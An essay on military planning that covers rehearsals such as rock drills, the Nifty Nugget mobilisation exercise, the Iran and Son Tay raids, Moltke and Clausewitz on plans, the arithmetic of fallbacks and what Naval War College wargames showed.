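Suppose the division lends the invented brigade at Hallow a second bridge. 180 vehicles can then cross between 0200 and 0330, so the plan passes the calculation it failed before. But the plan gives the military police from 2200 to 0130 to mark the roads and post guides. Their commander takes this to mean that the guides can leave at 0130, half an hour before the first tank needs them. The plan also leaves out who decides which column waits if a bridge closes. A police lieutenant at the junction may think it is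 her job, but the lieutenant colonel in charge of the tanks probably won't agree. Counting vehicles wouldn't reveal either problem, but both would come up quickly if the officers had to tell each other what they would be doing at 0200.

### From a backbrief to a full practice

The U.S. Army divides rehearsals into four types. In a *backbrief*, subordinates explain to the commander how they intend to do their part. In a *combined arms rehearsal*, leaders of different kinds of units, such as infantry, tanks and engineers, go through the operation together. A *support rehearsal* covers one function, such as artillery or supply. A *battle drill rehearsal* practises a set routine, such as reacting to an ambush.

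A backbrief is more useful than asking people to repeat their orders. The police commander could repeat "2200 to 0130" correctly and still send the guides home too early, but he would reveal the mistake if he had to describe what he planned to do that night.

Units can rehearse over the radio, on a map or sketch, on a model of the ground, with a few key people and vehicles, or with everyone. The figures below are rough guesses for the brigade at Hallow, and show how quickly the cost rises:

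| Rehearsal | Who takes part | Person-hours | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbrief | Commander with six unit leaders, 20 minutes each | 4 | Misread orders | Clashes between units |
| Terrain model | 40 leaders and staff, three hours | 120 | Clashes, missing authority | Wrong turnings in the dark |
| Reduced force | 200 leaders, guides and drivers, six hours | 1,200 | Wrong turnings, radios out of range | Traffic jams |
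| Full dress | 3,000 soldiers, ten hours | 30,000 | Traffic jams, breakdowns, slow work | Effects of enemy fire |

A full practice also uses fuel, wears out vehicles and may alert the enemy, according to the magazine Armchair General. Large exercises can be expensive. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff planned to spend $148 million on 41 exercises in fiscal 1979, an average of about $3.6 million each, according to GAO's *Improving The Effectiveness Of Joint Military Exercises* (1979).

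*Types of Rehearsals*, an old Army guide, criticises the 38 per cent of task forces at the Army's combat training centres that used only backbriefs, the type of rehearsal that takes the fewest resources but reveals fewer problems than hands-on practice. At Hallow, separate backbriefs would probably correct the police commander's mistake but leave open the question of who controls the bridges, because the lieutenant and the tank commander would never be in the room together. The brigade could hold backbriefs, go through the whole plan on a model, and then send a few drivers along the approach roads after dark. A full practice would take 250 times as many person-hours as the rehearsal on the model.

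### How to run a rock drill

Soldiers call a rehearsal on a terrain model a rock drill, after either the initials of "rehearsal of concept" (ROC) or the rocks that stand for units. The model can be a patch of ground with tape for roads and a blue cord for a river. The brigade's second-in-command usually directs the drill so the commander is free to listen and make decisions. Unit leaders speak for their own units, the intelligence officer plays the enemy, and a recorder writes down every change.

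The director works from a script that lists the events and who speaks at each one. A typical drill goes like this:

1. The director calls the roll and points out north, the river, the bridges and the ridge.
2. The intelligence officer places the enemy, and the leaders stand where their units will start.
3. The director announces the first event and its time.
4. The enemy acts. Each leader then walks to the unit's next position and says what the unit is doing, whom it reports to and what it is waiting for.
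5. When the plan requires a decision, the commander makes it and says who will pass it on.
6. After the last event, the director goes back and runs an alternative, such as the loss of one bridge.
7. The recorder reads out the changes, and the staff sends them to everyone as a written order.

When the drill for Hallow reaches 0330, the tank commander walks to the wood where his battalion forms up. The infantry commander walks to almost the same spot, because her soldiers are due to board their carriers beside the wood. Only one track leads out of it. The synchronisation matrix listed these movements in separate rows, but on the model the two officers bump into each other. They agree that the infantry will board 500 metres to the north.

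JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) recommends adding complications to army medics' rehearsals to see how people react and to practise the alternatives. In a military police manual published by The Black Vault, an online document archive, an outside observer plays the enemy. An outsider has less reason than the brigade's own staff to let the plan work. The leaders later walk through their movements using real radio procedures and call signs.

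A rock drill can easily turn into another planning meeting. If the leaders start redesigning the attack while gathered at the model, some will leave with the old plan in mind and others with the new one. The director should settle small changes on the spot and stop the drill for large ones. Somebody also has to follow up on the recorder's list. GAO found that problems identified in Crested Cap, a US exercise in Europe, kept recurring in later runs of the exercise.

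Units close to the enemy need shorter rehearsals, partly because one shell could kill all their assembled leaders. The task force in the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* rehearses on a huge terrain board before it deploys, but once in contact with the enemy, it gathers a few commanders and staff officers around a map in a garage or a dry riverbed.

### Nifty Nugget

National governments can fall into the same confusions as a brigade. In 1976 the US Army identified 186 problems during a 31-day mobilisation exercise, according to Creamer (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness*. From 10 to 30 October 1978 the Pentagon tested a much larger part of the mobilisation system in an exercise called Nifty Nugget. In the scenario, the Soviet Union and its allies attacked Western Europe without warning. Twenty-four military commands and 30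 civilian agencies had to reinforce the American forces there with about 400,000 troops and 350,000 tons of ammunition.

It was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staffs do their jobs while almost all the troops exist only on paper. The Logistics Management Institute's *Evaluation Plan* (1978) explains that no units mobilised, though the Army sent representatives of some larger reserve units to ten mobilisation stations. Stand-ins played the defense secretary and his main assistants, so the exercise couldn't show how quickly the real ones would decide. But it was a rehearsal for the many staff below them who would have handled a real mobilisation.

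The evaluators listed 15 suspected weaknesses in advance, including too few aircraft and ships and unclear authority between agencies. They intended to highlight events that confirmed their suspicions. Although this is a good way to find examples, it is unlikely to reveal that a suspicion is wrong. They also doubted that the exercise would realistically test relations between the organisations responsible for transport.

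In the exercise, Military Airlift Command received 27 validated requests to move the same unit to 27 different places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Power Projection Shortfall* (1988). A planner calculating how much the aircraft could carry would have missed this, because each request might look reasonable on its own. The players could not agree on what "mobilization" meant, the transport computer systems could not work together, and no single command had the authority to settle competing claims.

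Other failures came from jobs that nobody had planned for. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983) describes how medical facilities in Europe had too little room, so many casualties had to be flown to the United States. For every three of these flights, another aircraft had to take the medical kits back to Europe. Nearly a million American civilians also left Europe in a hurry and landed at US bases that were already struggling. Creamer adds that recalling trained veterans crippled some civilian agencies, as veterans then made up half of the Border Patrol.

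Some of the shortages should have been obvious without an exercise. The airlift command had 77 C-5As, its largest transport aircraft, and Air Force officials later estimated that carrying all the outsize equipment might have taken ten times as many. Together, the plans for different regions required many more aircraft than existed, and anyone allowed to see all the plans could have added up the numbers beforehand.

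The best-known figures are less reliable than the 27 requests. USTRANSCOM's official history, *10 Years of Excellence*, reports that analysts calculated a real conflict would have caused 400,000 casualties, and that 200,000 to 500,000 trained combat troops would have arrived late. The magazine's 1988 article says that all 400,000 troops sent to Europe were killed. This is probably a misreading, because casualties normally include the wounded, and the 1983 article says that much of the planned reinforcement never arrived. The casualty figure also depends on assumptions about a battle that nobody fought, whereas real staffs sent the conflicting requests.

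### What the government changed

The exercise led the Pentagon to set up the Joint Deployment Agency in 1979 to manage deployments. The agency could combine everyone's schedules, but it had no authority to make the Army, Navy and Air Force transport organisations correct them. The follow-up exercise in 1980, Proud Spirit, was easier, with no simulated fighting and most American civilians already home. The staffs still had trouble matching aircraft with their loads, and an overloaded computer held commanders' questions about their units for 12 hours. Officials saw marked improvement by the Proud Saber exercise in November 1982.

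The larger fix took until October 1987, when US Transportation Command began work. Congress first had to repeal a law that prohibited such a command, and until 1992 the command's authority was mostly limited to wartime. The three-week Nifty Nugget exercise had exposed the lack of a single authority, but the organisations that would lose some of their own authority had good reasons to resist creating one.

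Creamer also lists FEMA, the federal emergency agency created in 1979, among the exercise's results. The exercise may have shaped FEMA's work, but it can't be why the agency was set up, because the evaluation plan already mentions FEMA by name and is dated 23 October 1978, when the exercise was still running.

In 1990 and 1991, Transportation Command moved nearly 504,000 passengers and 3.6 million tons of dry cargo for the war against Iraq. Creamer gives the exercises much of the credit. They probably helped, but the command had about seven months for that deployment, whereas the troops in Nifty Nugget were needed within days. After the Cold War, the government dropped most of its large mobilisation exercises. The Army revived some on a smaller scale after a crisis with North Korea in 2017–18.

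### The revival of Nifty Nugget

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 calls for a new version. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to a summary by the National Guard's association (NGAUS, *FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). The provision, Section 383 according to the reservists' association ROA, concerns a war in the Indo-Pacific, for instance over Taiwan. Military Times reports that the Pentagon must assess transport, supply, and coordination between US agencies and with allies. It must also estimate how many reservists could reinforce active units within 30, 60 and 90 days, and list their civilian skills. The Pentagon's report is due about two years after the act.

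It matters whether the Pentagon treats this as a study or an exercise. Military Times mostly calls it a study, but The Washington Times (2025) quotes the act as requiring a "reserve mobilization exercise" modelled on Nifty Nugget. A study based on personnel files could show a shortage of reservists with a certain skill, but it would be unlikely to reveal 27 orders for the same unit, because nobody would be sending orders.

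The Marine Corps plans to gather its reservists in Louisiana in 2027 for a live event, its largest mobilisation exercise since the Korean War, according to *Marines plan massive reserve mobilization exercise for 2027* (Seck, 2026). The exercise can show how many people turn up and how long it takes to process them, but not what happens when all the services ask for the same aircraft, because only one service is taking part.

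Officials may be tempted to make the exercise easy enough to pass. Katherine Kuzminski, who studied mobilisation at the think tank CNAS, told Military Times that Nifty Nugget was not a failure, because its purpose was to expose gaps. To encourage officials to expose them, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ran the 1978 exercise as "no-fault", meaning that nobody would lose their job over a bad result.

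### The rescue attempt in Iran

On 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to help rescue hostages from the US embassy in Tehran. They were to fly nearly 600 nautical miles at night to a desert site called Desert One, refuel from C-130 transport aircraft and collect the rescue force. The mission needed at least six working helicopters to continue from there. One crew abandoned their helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. A second helicopter turned back in a dust cloud when its instruments failed, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. The commander called off the mission with five left. During the withdrawal a helicopter hit a C-130, and eight men died.

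Six senior officers reviewed the operation in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The force trained for five and a half months, mostly as separate parts in different places, and held several joint exercises, but the whole force never practised the final plan together. After some exercises, the C-130 crews flew home and sent their comments instead of meeting the helicopter crews. The refuelling practice in mid-April involved two C-130s and four helicopters, fewer than at Desert One.

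On the night, 28 aircraft engines made it hard to hear anyone, and people were barely recognisable in the dark. The commander at the site had no command post that others could identify. When men told the helicopter crews to leave their aircraft and board the C-130s, some pilots had to ask who the men were and whether they had the authority to give that order. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal could well have exposed these problems. They recommended visible, very inexpensive markings such as armbands.

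They also concluded that better command at Desert One would not have changed the outcome, because too few helicopters had arrived in working order. The lack of a full rehearsal may have mattered more earlier in the flight. The pilot who turned back in the dust was about 25 minutes from clear air. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known the weather was good at Desert One, and his helicopter would have been the sixth in working order. The crew of the leading C-130 knew about the weather but did not tell him, because the force was keeping radio communication to a minimum.

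A rehearsal might have revealed this danger if the organisers had scattered the helicopters and withheld information from some pilots, but practising in clear air with everyone in formation would not have. The mission might have failed even with six working helicopters, because the helicopters reached Desert One up to 85 minutes late and had only a few hours of darkness left.

The planners avoided a full rehearsal for fear of giving the operation away. Secrecy was essential, and they preserved it. The reviewers thought the force could have trained together more often under a cover story, but admitted that nobody could say how much more exposure was safe. *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to the national security adviser, was harsher. It said the evidence led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations.

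### The Son Tay raid

One of the six reviewers, Lieutenant General Leroy Manor, had commanded a much more heavily rehearsed raid. In November 1970 his force flew to Son Tay, a camp near Hanoi, to free American prisoners of war. The raiders had practised for months in Florida on a full-size mock-up of the camp, going through the assault about 170 times. During the raid, one helicopter landed its men at the wrong compound, a few hundred metres away. The others switched to a plan they had rehearsed in case that group was lost. The raiders left in under half an hour without losing a man.

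Two raids can't establish that rehearsal explains the different outcomes. The Iran mission was longer and more complicated, and it depended on hiding in a hostile country. At Son Tay, a C-130 guided the helicopters to the target. The Iran reviewers thought guide aircraft would most likely have brought the missing helicopter to Desert One, so the lack of them might alone explain much of the difference. Planners with plenty of time to rehearse also have more time to gather intelligence and fix their equipment. Better evidence would come from a training centre that gave many similar units the same mission and chose at random which ones held a full rehearsal.

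Calling Son Tay the successful raid is also debatable. Neither raid freed anyone, and the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners out of Son Tay months earlier. Practice had made the raiders fast and helped them recover from a bad landing, but they could not have learned from a mock-up in Florida that the real camp was empty.

The dust over Iran was a similar problem. Crews training in the western United States could not practise for it because nobody had told them to expect it. Rehearsals also leave out the fear of being killed, and an enemy played by a colleague rarely tries as hard as a real one. GAO found that rules protecting wildlife and the environment also significantly limited the realism of exercises in the United States.

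## Planning for change once the plan meets an opponent

Rehearsal makes people quick at carrying out a plan, but a capable enemy will soon give them reasons to change it. Soldiers often say that no plan survives contact with the enemy. They credit the saying to Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who directed Prussia's campaigns against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. His nephew was the Moltke who took over Schlieffen's plan.

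### Moltke and Eisenhower on plans

Moltke's own sentence was more limited. In an 1871 essay, he wrote that a campaign plan cannot reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (quoted in translation on the quotation site WIST). *There's an old saying* (O'Toole, 2012) cites a German printing from 1880 and an English version from January 1891. In the English version, Moltke adds that only civilians imagine that a campaign carries out an original plan settled in every detail.

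The popular saying leaves out Moltke's qualifiers "with any certainty" and "main". He argued that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what will follow. A staff could plan in detail up to that battle, and in 1870 Moltke's staff sent the army to the French frontier by railway timetable. He also thought that some control over events remained possible after the battle. Samuels quotes his remark that war had never degenerated into "blind arbitrariness".

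Moltke held the same view at 89. In a letter of January 1890, printed in Wilkinson's *The Brain of an Army*, he explained that a campaign plan changes after the first great collision, and that success or failure leads to operations nobody originally intended. He thought this was also true of statesmen, since a government's final demands depend on whether its army has been winning. CNAS's *Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008) includes his description of strategy as "a system of ad hoc expedients", but in the same passage he calls it the development of an original idea as circumstances change, so he was not arguing against planning.

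US President Dwight Eisenhower said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything" on 14 November 1957. He was speaking to a conference of civilian executives who would take government posts in an emergency. The text at the Eisenhower Library shows that he had heard the saying in the Army long before. Richard Nixon, his vice president, later quoted him as saying "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", according to WIST (2010).

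Eisenhower introduced the remark with a story, which Chemjobber's *Quote of the day from Ike* (2015) reproduces. Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought this silly and replaced them with maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg, where they thought an American army might fight. About two years later, the American army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Eisenhower argued that an emergency is unexpected by definition, so people have to throw out their plans and start again, but they can't do so intelligently unless they have been planning.

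The story doesn't quite fit this moral. Officers could learn to plan just as well on a map of Gettysburg, but those who had studied Champagne would also have known its roads. Some details in a discarded plan, such as distances and bridge capacities, are still useful in the next one.

### Two readings of Clausewitz

Historians disagree about how far Clausewitz thought a planner could foresee the enemy's reactions. Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear. In a linear system, doubling the cause doubles the effect, and people can solve a problem by solving its parts separately and adding up the answers. Beyerchen's reading is that neither is true of war, because each side keeps reacting to the other. Clausewitz compared the two sides to wrestlers, who get into positions that neither could hold without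 the other's weight. He also wrote that the very nature of interaction "is bound to make it unpredictable".

Beyerchen emphasizes another of Clausewitz's images, an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum swinging over three magnets obeys Newton's laws, but a difference in its starting position too small to measure will send it along a different path. Small causes can also have large effects in war, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

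Terence Holmes, in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War*, argues that Clausewitz saw prediction as an important part of strategy that could bring decisive advantages. On this reading, a good plan already anticipates the enemy's responses, so they won't necessarily wreck it. Friction makes the plan hard to carry out, and what Clausewitz called military genius is above all the ability to carry it out anyway.

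According to Samuels, most writers have accepted Beyerchen's case, and Clausewitz's sentence about interaction is hard to explain away. But the two readings differ less over what a planner should do. Beyerchen accepts that we can predict the general pattern of the pendulum's swing, though not its exact path. Clausewitz wrote that a plan rests partly on conjectures, some of which turn out wrong, so strategists must go with the army and keep adjusting the plan. At Hallow, nobody can know whether the enemy will shell the bridge at 0220 or at 0300, but any competent planner can expect shelling and prepare for it.

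Holmes's advice is risky for a planner who makes only one prediction. In 1940 the German generals predicted that the Red Army would collapse within weeks, and their own army did not get the special winter clothing it would need if they were wrong.

### Branches, sequels and decision points

A branch is a prepared alternative in case events change during an operation, for example if the enemy destroys a bridge. A sequel is an operation prepared to follow a particular outcome. If the brigade at Hallow takes the ridge, the rest of the division passes through the brigade. If the attack fails, the brigade falls back to hold the far bank, which will be much easier if ammunition is already there.

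Each branch needs a decision point, the latest moment when the commander can still choose it, and a list of what the commander must know by then. Planners find that moment by working backwards. Suppose one of the two bridges at Hallow may not be ready by 0200. The tanks would then use the other bridge first, from 0200 to 0330, and attack on time with the infantry on foot. It takes 20 minutes to tell the police and the drivers and to clear the carriers off the approach road. The commander must therefore decide by 0140, and a report from the engineers at 0150 would be too late.

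The brigade might have these decision points:

| Decide by | What the commander must know | Who finds out | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2145 | Whether the far bank is firm and free of the enemy | Scouts | Postpone the crossing by a night |
| 0140 | Whether both bridges will open by 0200 | Engineers | Tanks cross first, infantry attack on foot |
| 0400 | Whether the enemy's reserve is moving to the ridge | A patrol watching the road behind it | Reserve company blocks the road |
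| 0600 | Whether the ridge has fallen | Infantry | Fall back to hold the far bank |

Writing the table also shows that the nine-step plan is missing a patrol to watch that road. Without one, the commander would have an alternative but would not know when to use it.

A staff can't prepare for everything. Even four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers, and nobody can write 16 plans in a night. It makes sense to prepare branches for the few events that are both likely and damaging, and to deal with the rest another way.

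### Reserves and command by intent

A reserve is a force the commander has not yet committed. Unlike a branch, it can help against an event nobody foresaw. But its troops don't take part in the main attack, and once the commander has sent them in, he has nothing left for the next surprise until he can assemble another reserve.

Orders can also leave room for change. Daniel Hughes, editor of *Moltke on the Art of War*, describes guidelines from Moltke's early years as chief of the Prussian general staff. Under them, commanders were to order as little as possible, leave the details to subordinates, and demand only what was practicable.

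In an order of this kind, the commander explains what he wants to achieve and why. Suppose the tank battalion at Hallow has orders to form up in the wood by 0415, and its commander finds the wood on fire. If he knows only the place and the time, he has to ask for instructions. If he also knows that the brigade must take the ridge before daylight so that the division can cross behind it, he can pick another spot and tell the infantry where he is.

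Samuels connects these styles of command with the argument over Clausewitz. Armies that consider war unpredictable encourage initiative because they expect the officer on the spot to know more than headquarters does, while those that consider it broadly predictable rely on detailed plans and strict obedience.

Most plans need both fixed arrangements and room for initiative, because one officer's initiative can get in another's way. In August 1870 General Karl von Steinmetz took his army across the path of a neighbouring one, and some of his troops started a battle at Spicheren that Moltke had not planned. The Prussians won, but the battle disrupted Moltke's arrangements for a larger one. Even an army that trusts its subordinates has to settle which units use which roads, and when.

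### The Ardennes, December 1944

On 16 December 1944 the German army attacked a weak part of the American line in the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg, and took the Allied high command by surprise. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, describes his first moves in a report reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum. He advised General Omar Bradley to send one armoured division from the south and another from the north towards the flanks of the attack. He had the armies on either side alert any divisions they could spare. His staff began moving his own reserves, including the 101st Airborne Division, which went to Bastogne. It was not clear until 18 December that the Germans were making an all-out effort, so waiting for certainty would have delayed his response by up to two days.

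South of the attack, General George Patton's Third Army was preparing its own offensive east into Germany. His intelligence officer had warned earlier in December that the Germans might attack to the north, and Patton had told his staff to start planning for it. When Eisenhower met his commanders at Verdun on 19 December, Patton's staff already had outline plans for three lines of advance, and Patton could start any of them by telephoning a code word. Third Army turned north and attacked on 22 December. Its tanks reached the surrounded troops in Bastogne on 26 December.

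Much of this story comes from Eisenhower, Patton and their staffs, and it makes them look good. But the dates of the attack and the relief are not in doubt, and a staff starting from nothing could hardly have turned an army 90 degrees in three days in winter. Patton's staff had foreseen roughly where the Germans would attack, though not when or how strongly, and that was enough to start choosing roads.

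The change also meant that Patton had to give up his own offensive and that Eisenhower had few reserves left once the airborne troops had gone forward.

### The arithmetic of steps and fallbacks

If a plan needs all ten of its independent steps to succeed, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the plan has about a 35 per cent chance of working (0.9^10).

If every step has an independent fallback that also works 90 per cent of the time, a step fails only if both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so the chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

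Few fallbacks are fully independent. A ferry can replace a bridge, but the same artillery may stop both. Suppose half of each route's 10 per cent chance of failure comes from a cause that defeats both routes. In 1,000 attempts at a step, the shared cause stops both routes 50 times. In the other 950 attempts, the main route fails 50 times for reasons of its own, and the fallback works in all but two or three of those cases. The step therefore succeeds about 947 times in 1,000, and a plan with ten such steps succeeds about 58 per cent of the time (0.947^10).

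| Plan | Chance for each step | Chance for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No fallbacks | 90% | 35% |
| Independent fallbacks | 99% | 90% |
| Half the failures shared | 94.7% | 58% |

Adding more fallbacks with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared causes alone limit the plan's chance of success to 0.95^10, or 60 per cent. A brigade that already has a bridge and a ferry would gain more by silencing the enemy's guns than by finding a second ferry.

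These sums ignore the time and troops that fallbacks take. Suppose each fallback delays the plan by half an hour, and the plan has only half an hour to spare. Or suppose the same reserve company is the fallback for all ten steps, and the commander can use it only once. Either way, the plan can survive only one failure. The chance that every main route works is 35 per cent. The chance that exactly one fails and its fallback works is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 × 0.9, which is also 35 per cent. The plan therefore succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, not 90. A staff can catch double counting of the reserve by giving it its own row in the synchronisation matrix.

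The sums also leave out an opponent who adapts. If the enemy sees the brigade switch to a fallback and can cut the fallback's chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent, each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 60 per cent. Unlike bad weather, an enemy can also look for the weakest step. If he can reduce the chance of just one step to 50 per cent, the plan has at most a 50 per cent chance of success, however good the fallbacks for the other nine. An opponent that adapts faster than people can, as an AI system might, would lower the plan's chances further.

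### When a list of steps misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps, as people sometimes do to argue that a plan will almost certainly fail, can understate the plan's chances. It does so if the planner would notice a failed step and have the time and means to try something else, or if the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose all ten steps at Hallow will succeed if the enemy doesn't know about the crossing and fail if he does, and there is a 90 per cent chance that he doesn't know. The plan then has a 90 per cent chance of working, not the 35 per cent you get by multiplying ten separate 90 per cent chances.

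The result also depends on how finely someone divides the plan. If a critic splits a step with a 90 per cent chance of success into three and gives each of them 90 per cent, the chance of completing that part falls to 73 per cent, although the task is no harder. To keep the combined chance at 90 per cent, each of the three would need about 96.5 per cent.

A list of steps overstates the planner's chances if it omits a necessary one, as the German central army group's transport officer did when he forgot that someone had to unload the trains. It also overstates them if the planner counts fallbacks that depend on the same road, reserve or overworked commander. Before giving credit for a fallback, a reader can ask who would notice that the main route had failed, how long the switch would take, and what else would need the same troops at that hour. If the planner can't answer, leaving the step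 at 90 per cent is safer.

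## Judging what a wargame result shows

Even a wargame with fair umpires and a capable Red supports some conclusions much better than others. This matters to planners who multiply the chances of a plan's steps, because they may want to take those chances from a wargame.

Suppose the brigade at Hallow plays its original plan, with one bridge, and Red keeps the ridge. The officers might come away with four claims:

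- 150 vehicles can't cross the bridge between 0200 and 0330.
- Nobody has the authority to decide which column waits.
- A commander whose bridge is under fire will send in his reserve too early.
- The crossing will probably fail.

The claim about the bridge is arithmetic, and the game only prompted someone to do the sum. One example establishes the gap in authority, and the staff can confirm it by reading the orders. The claim about the reserve is harder to support, because so far only one commander has done this, on one afternoon. The claim that the crossing will probably fail depends on the enemy's choices, the weather and the umpires' figures, among other things, and the brigade has played the crossing only once.

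The brigade would learn even less from winning the game. If each game has a 50% chance of exposing a particular fault, there is a one in eight chance that three independent games will all miss it.

### What kind of knowledge a game produces

Rubel calls the knowledge that comes from games "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and likely links between cause and effect, but someone still has to judge whether they would hold in a real war. He relies on a scale by John Hanley, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on wargaming. The scale runs from problems in which everything is known, such as the load a bridge can bear, through problems with known odds and problems that depend on an opponent's free choice, to problems in which people don't know enough to say which factors matter. Rubel places war in general in the last group. The count of vehicles at Hallow belongs to the first kind,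 but a forecast of the whole crossing involves all four.

The way umpires decide results also limits what an outcome can show. In free adjudication, umpires may choose results to produce a situation the director needs, as Van Riper says the organisers did with Blue's ship losses in Millennium Challenge 2002. Rubel thinks such games can still uncover defects in plans, but cannot show who would win. Strict rules make the outcome more meaningful if they represent combat well.

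Luck can decide a single game. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit. It scored four or five hits in a row and crippled a larger Blue fleet, and a Blue player protested that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". The probability of five hits in a row is 0.2^5, or about three in 10,000. Playing the game a thousand times would show how rare this result was, but most wargames are played only once.

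Players' decisions are also biased. Rubel finds that players are more aggressive than real commanders, because nobody dies, no subordinate protests, and the game ends before they need the forces they have wasted. The directors can add to this bias. In the college's Global War Game of 2000, they pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership for quick decisions. This allowed Blue's commanders to strike first, and they won an overwhelming victory. The report praised fast, networked command, but Rubel, who was there, thinks the unrealistic portrayal of the leadership invalidated that conclusion.

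### Why games persuade people

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that a game gives its players a "synthetic experience". A reader can put a novel down, but a player has to act, defend the decision to other people and deal with the consequences. They draw on literary theory and neuroscience, including an experiment in which students read about George Washington's election, and those given a suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he was the first president. They concede that this doesn't prove much.

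If they are right, games are good preparation for decisions under stress. But players would be just as moved by a game with false facts. Perla and McGrady give the example of Dark Winter, a June 2001 game about a smallpox attack on the United States, in which former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider much too high. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others.

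Nunn later described the players' "simulated shock, stress, and horror" to Congress and said that the country was unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, but the players' experience was not evidence of that, because the designers had chosen the size of the epidemic themselves.

Downes-Martin, who commented on a draft of the article, pointed out that *Mein Kampf* was also a powerful narrative. He wants wargaming to become more of a science. Perla and McGrady accept that powerful narratives can be dangerous, but leave open how to combine narrative with science. They also admit that games like Dark Winter are hard to record fully and to repeat, which is a serious obstacle to making them scientific.

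Designers also leave out things they would rather not imagine. Perla and McGrady doubt that a game of the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like the American abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, yet few designers would have thought to include it. So an event's absence from a game is poor evidence that it won't happen.

### The American games before the Pacific War

The US Naval War College at Newport, Rhode Island, offers an unusually good chance to compare games with a later war. Its students played more than 300 recorded games between 1919 and 1941. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 games that covered a whole campaign.

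Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied at the Naval War College and later commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the college in 1960 that so many people had gamed the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The historian Craig Symonds gives a version of the remark in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning* in which Nimitz made an exception for Japanese kamikaze attacks.

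The US Navy had planned to sail straight to the Philippines. In the 1933 game, Japanese night torpedo attacks left only seven American battleships undamaged on arrival, and the Japanese battle fleet had not yet fought. Friedman writes in an essay for Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the evaluator's comments on this game led the head of the Navy to revise the plan. The new plan was to advance by seizing islands on the way, as the Navy did in 1943–45.

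The game revealed a problem that officers could confirm without trusting its count of damaged ships. They could see from a chart that a battleship holed below the waterline had nowhere beyond Hawaii to go for repairs. Even so, Rubel notes that earlier games had pointed to the islands for years before the Navy gave up the direct route.

Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, credits the games with several other changes. They showed that aircraft losses would be enormous, so the Navy prepared to train far more pilots, while Japan did not. They also showed that bombs would often disable carriers' flight decks, so the Navy looked for decks that crews could repair quickly. A student, Commander Roscoe MacFall, devised a circular formation for a fleet that might be attacked from any side, and his classmate Nimitz persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

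Friedman also lists what the games missed:

- Carriers replaced battleships as the most important ships.
- Radar let carriers direct their fighters against incoming aircraft. Before the war, officers had assumed that a carrier was probably doomed once the enemy found it.
- Germany's victories in Europe exposed the Asian colonies to Japan, and the United States ended up defending Australia and fighting in the Solomon Islands.
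- American submarines fought a huge campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which the games had included only on a small scale. Powers explains that naval planners saw attacks on enemy capital ships as the submarine's most important job.

No surviving game included the attack on Pearl Harbor either. One did include a surprise submarine attack on the fleet in California. But the college taught players to weigh likely gains against likely losses, and by that method a carrier raid on Hawaii looked too dangerous. Players could also take an hour over a move that represented three minutes of battle, which prepared them poorly for the confused night fighting in the Solomons.

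Nimitz's remark is therefore a fair tribute to his education but a misleading history of the games. Friedman calls them an encyclopaedia of possible kinds of warfare, which means they didn't show which kind would happen. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel argues that the games succeeded by giving officers experience, not by predicting the war, because those officers could win a war quite unlike the one they had expected.

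The evidence that the games changed particular decisions, such as the route across the Pacific, is much stronger than the evidence that they contributed to victory. When the United States entered the war, every American admiral but one had attended the college, so those who did badly had played the games too. Friedman compares the Americans with the British, whose naval college held one game a year and whose record in carrier warfare was less distinguished. But the Royal Navy was also fighting Germany and Italy in European waters, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Another Hoover Institution essay treats Nimitz's remark as part of a myth and points out that the Navy often ignored the games.

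### The games that people remember

With so many games played at Newport, some resemblance to the real war was almost certain. If each of the 127 campaigns against Japan had a 5 per cent chance of matching the war in some striking way by luck, about six would be expected to match, and the chance of at least one match would be over 99 per cent (1 − 0.95^127).

People also forget the games that matched nothing that later happened. Britain was the enemy in 52 of the college's 106 tactical games. Nobody counts these as failed forecasts, and they are right not to, because the college chose the Royal Navy as the toughest opponent available. The games against Japan were also mostly training, so it is inconsistent to count their successes as forecasts.

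A game remembered for its accurate prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. In the game aboard the *Yamato*, two carriers were lost to high-level bombers. The Naval War College Museum points out that these bombers hit nothing in the real battle, so a planner who believed the game's result would have prepared for the wrong attack.

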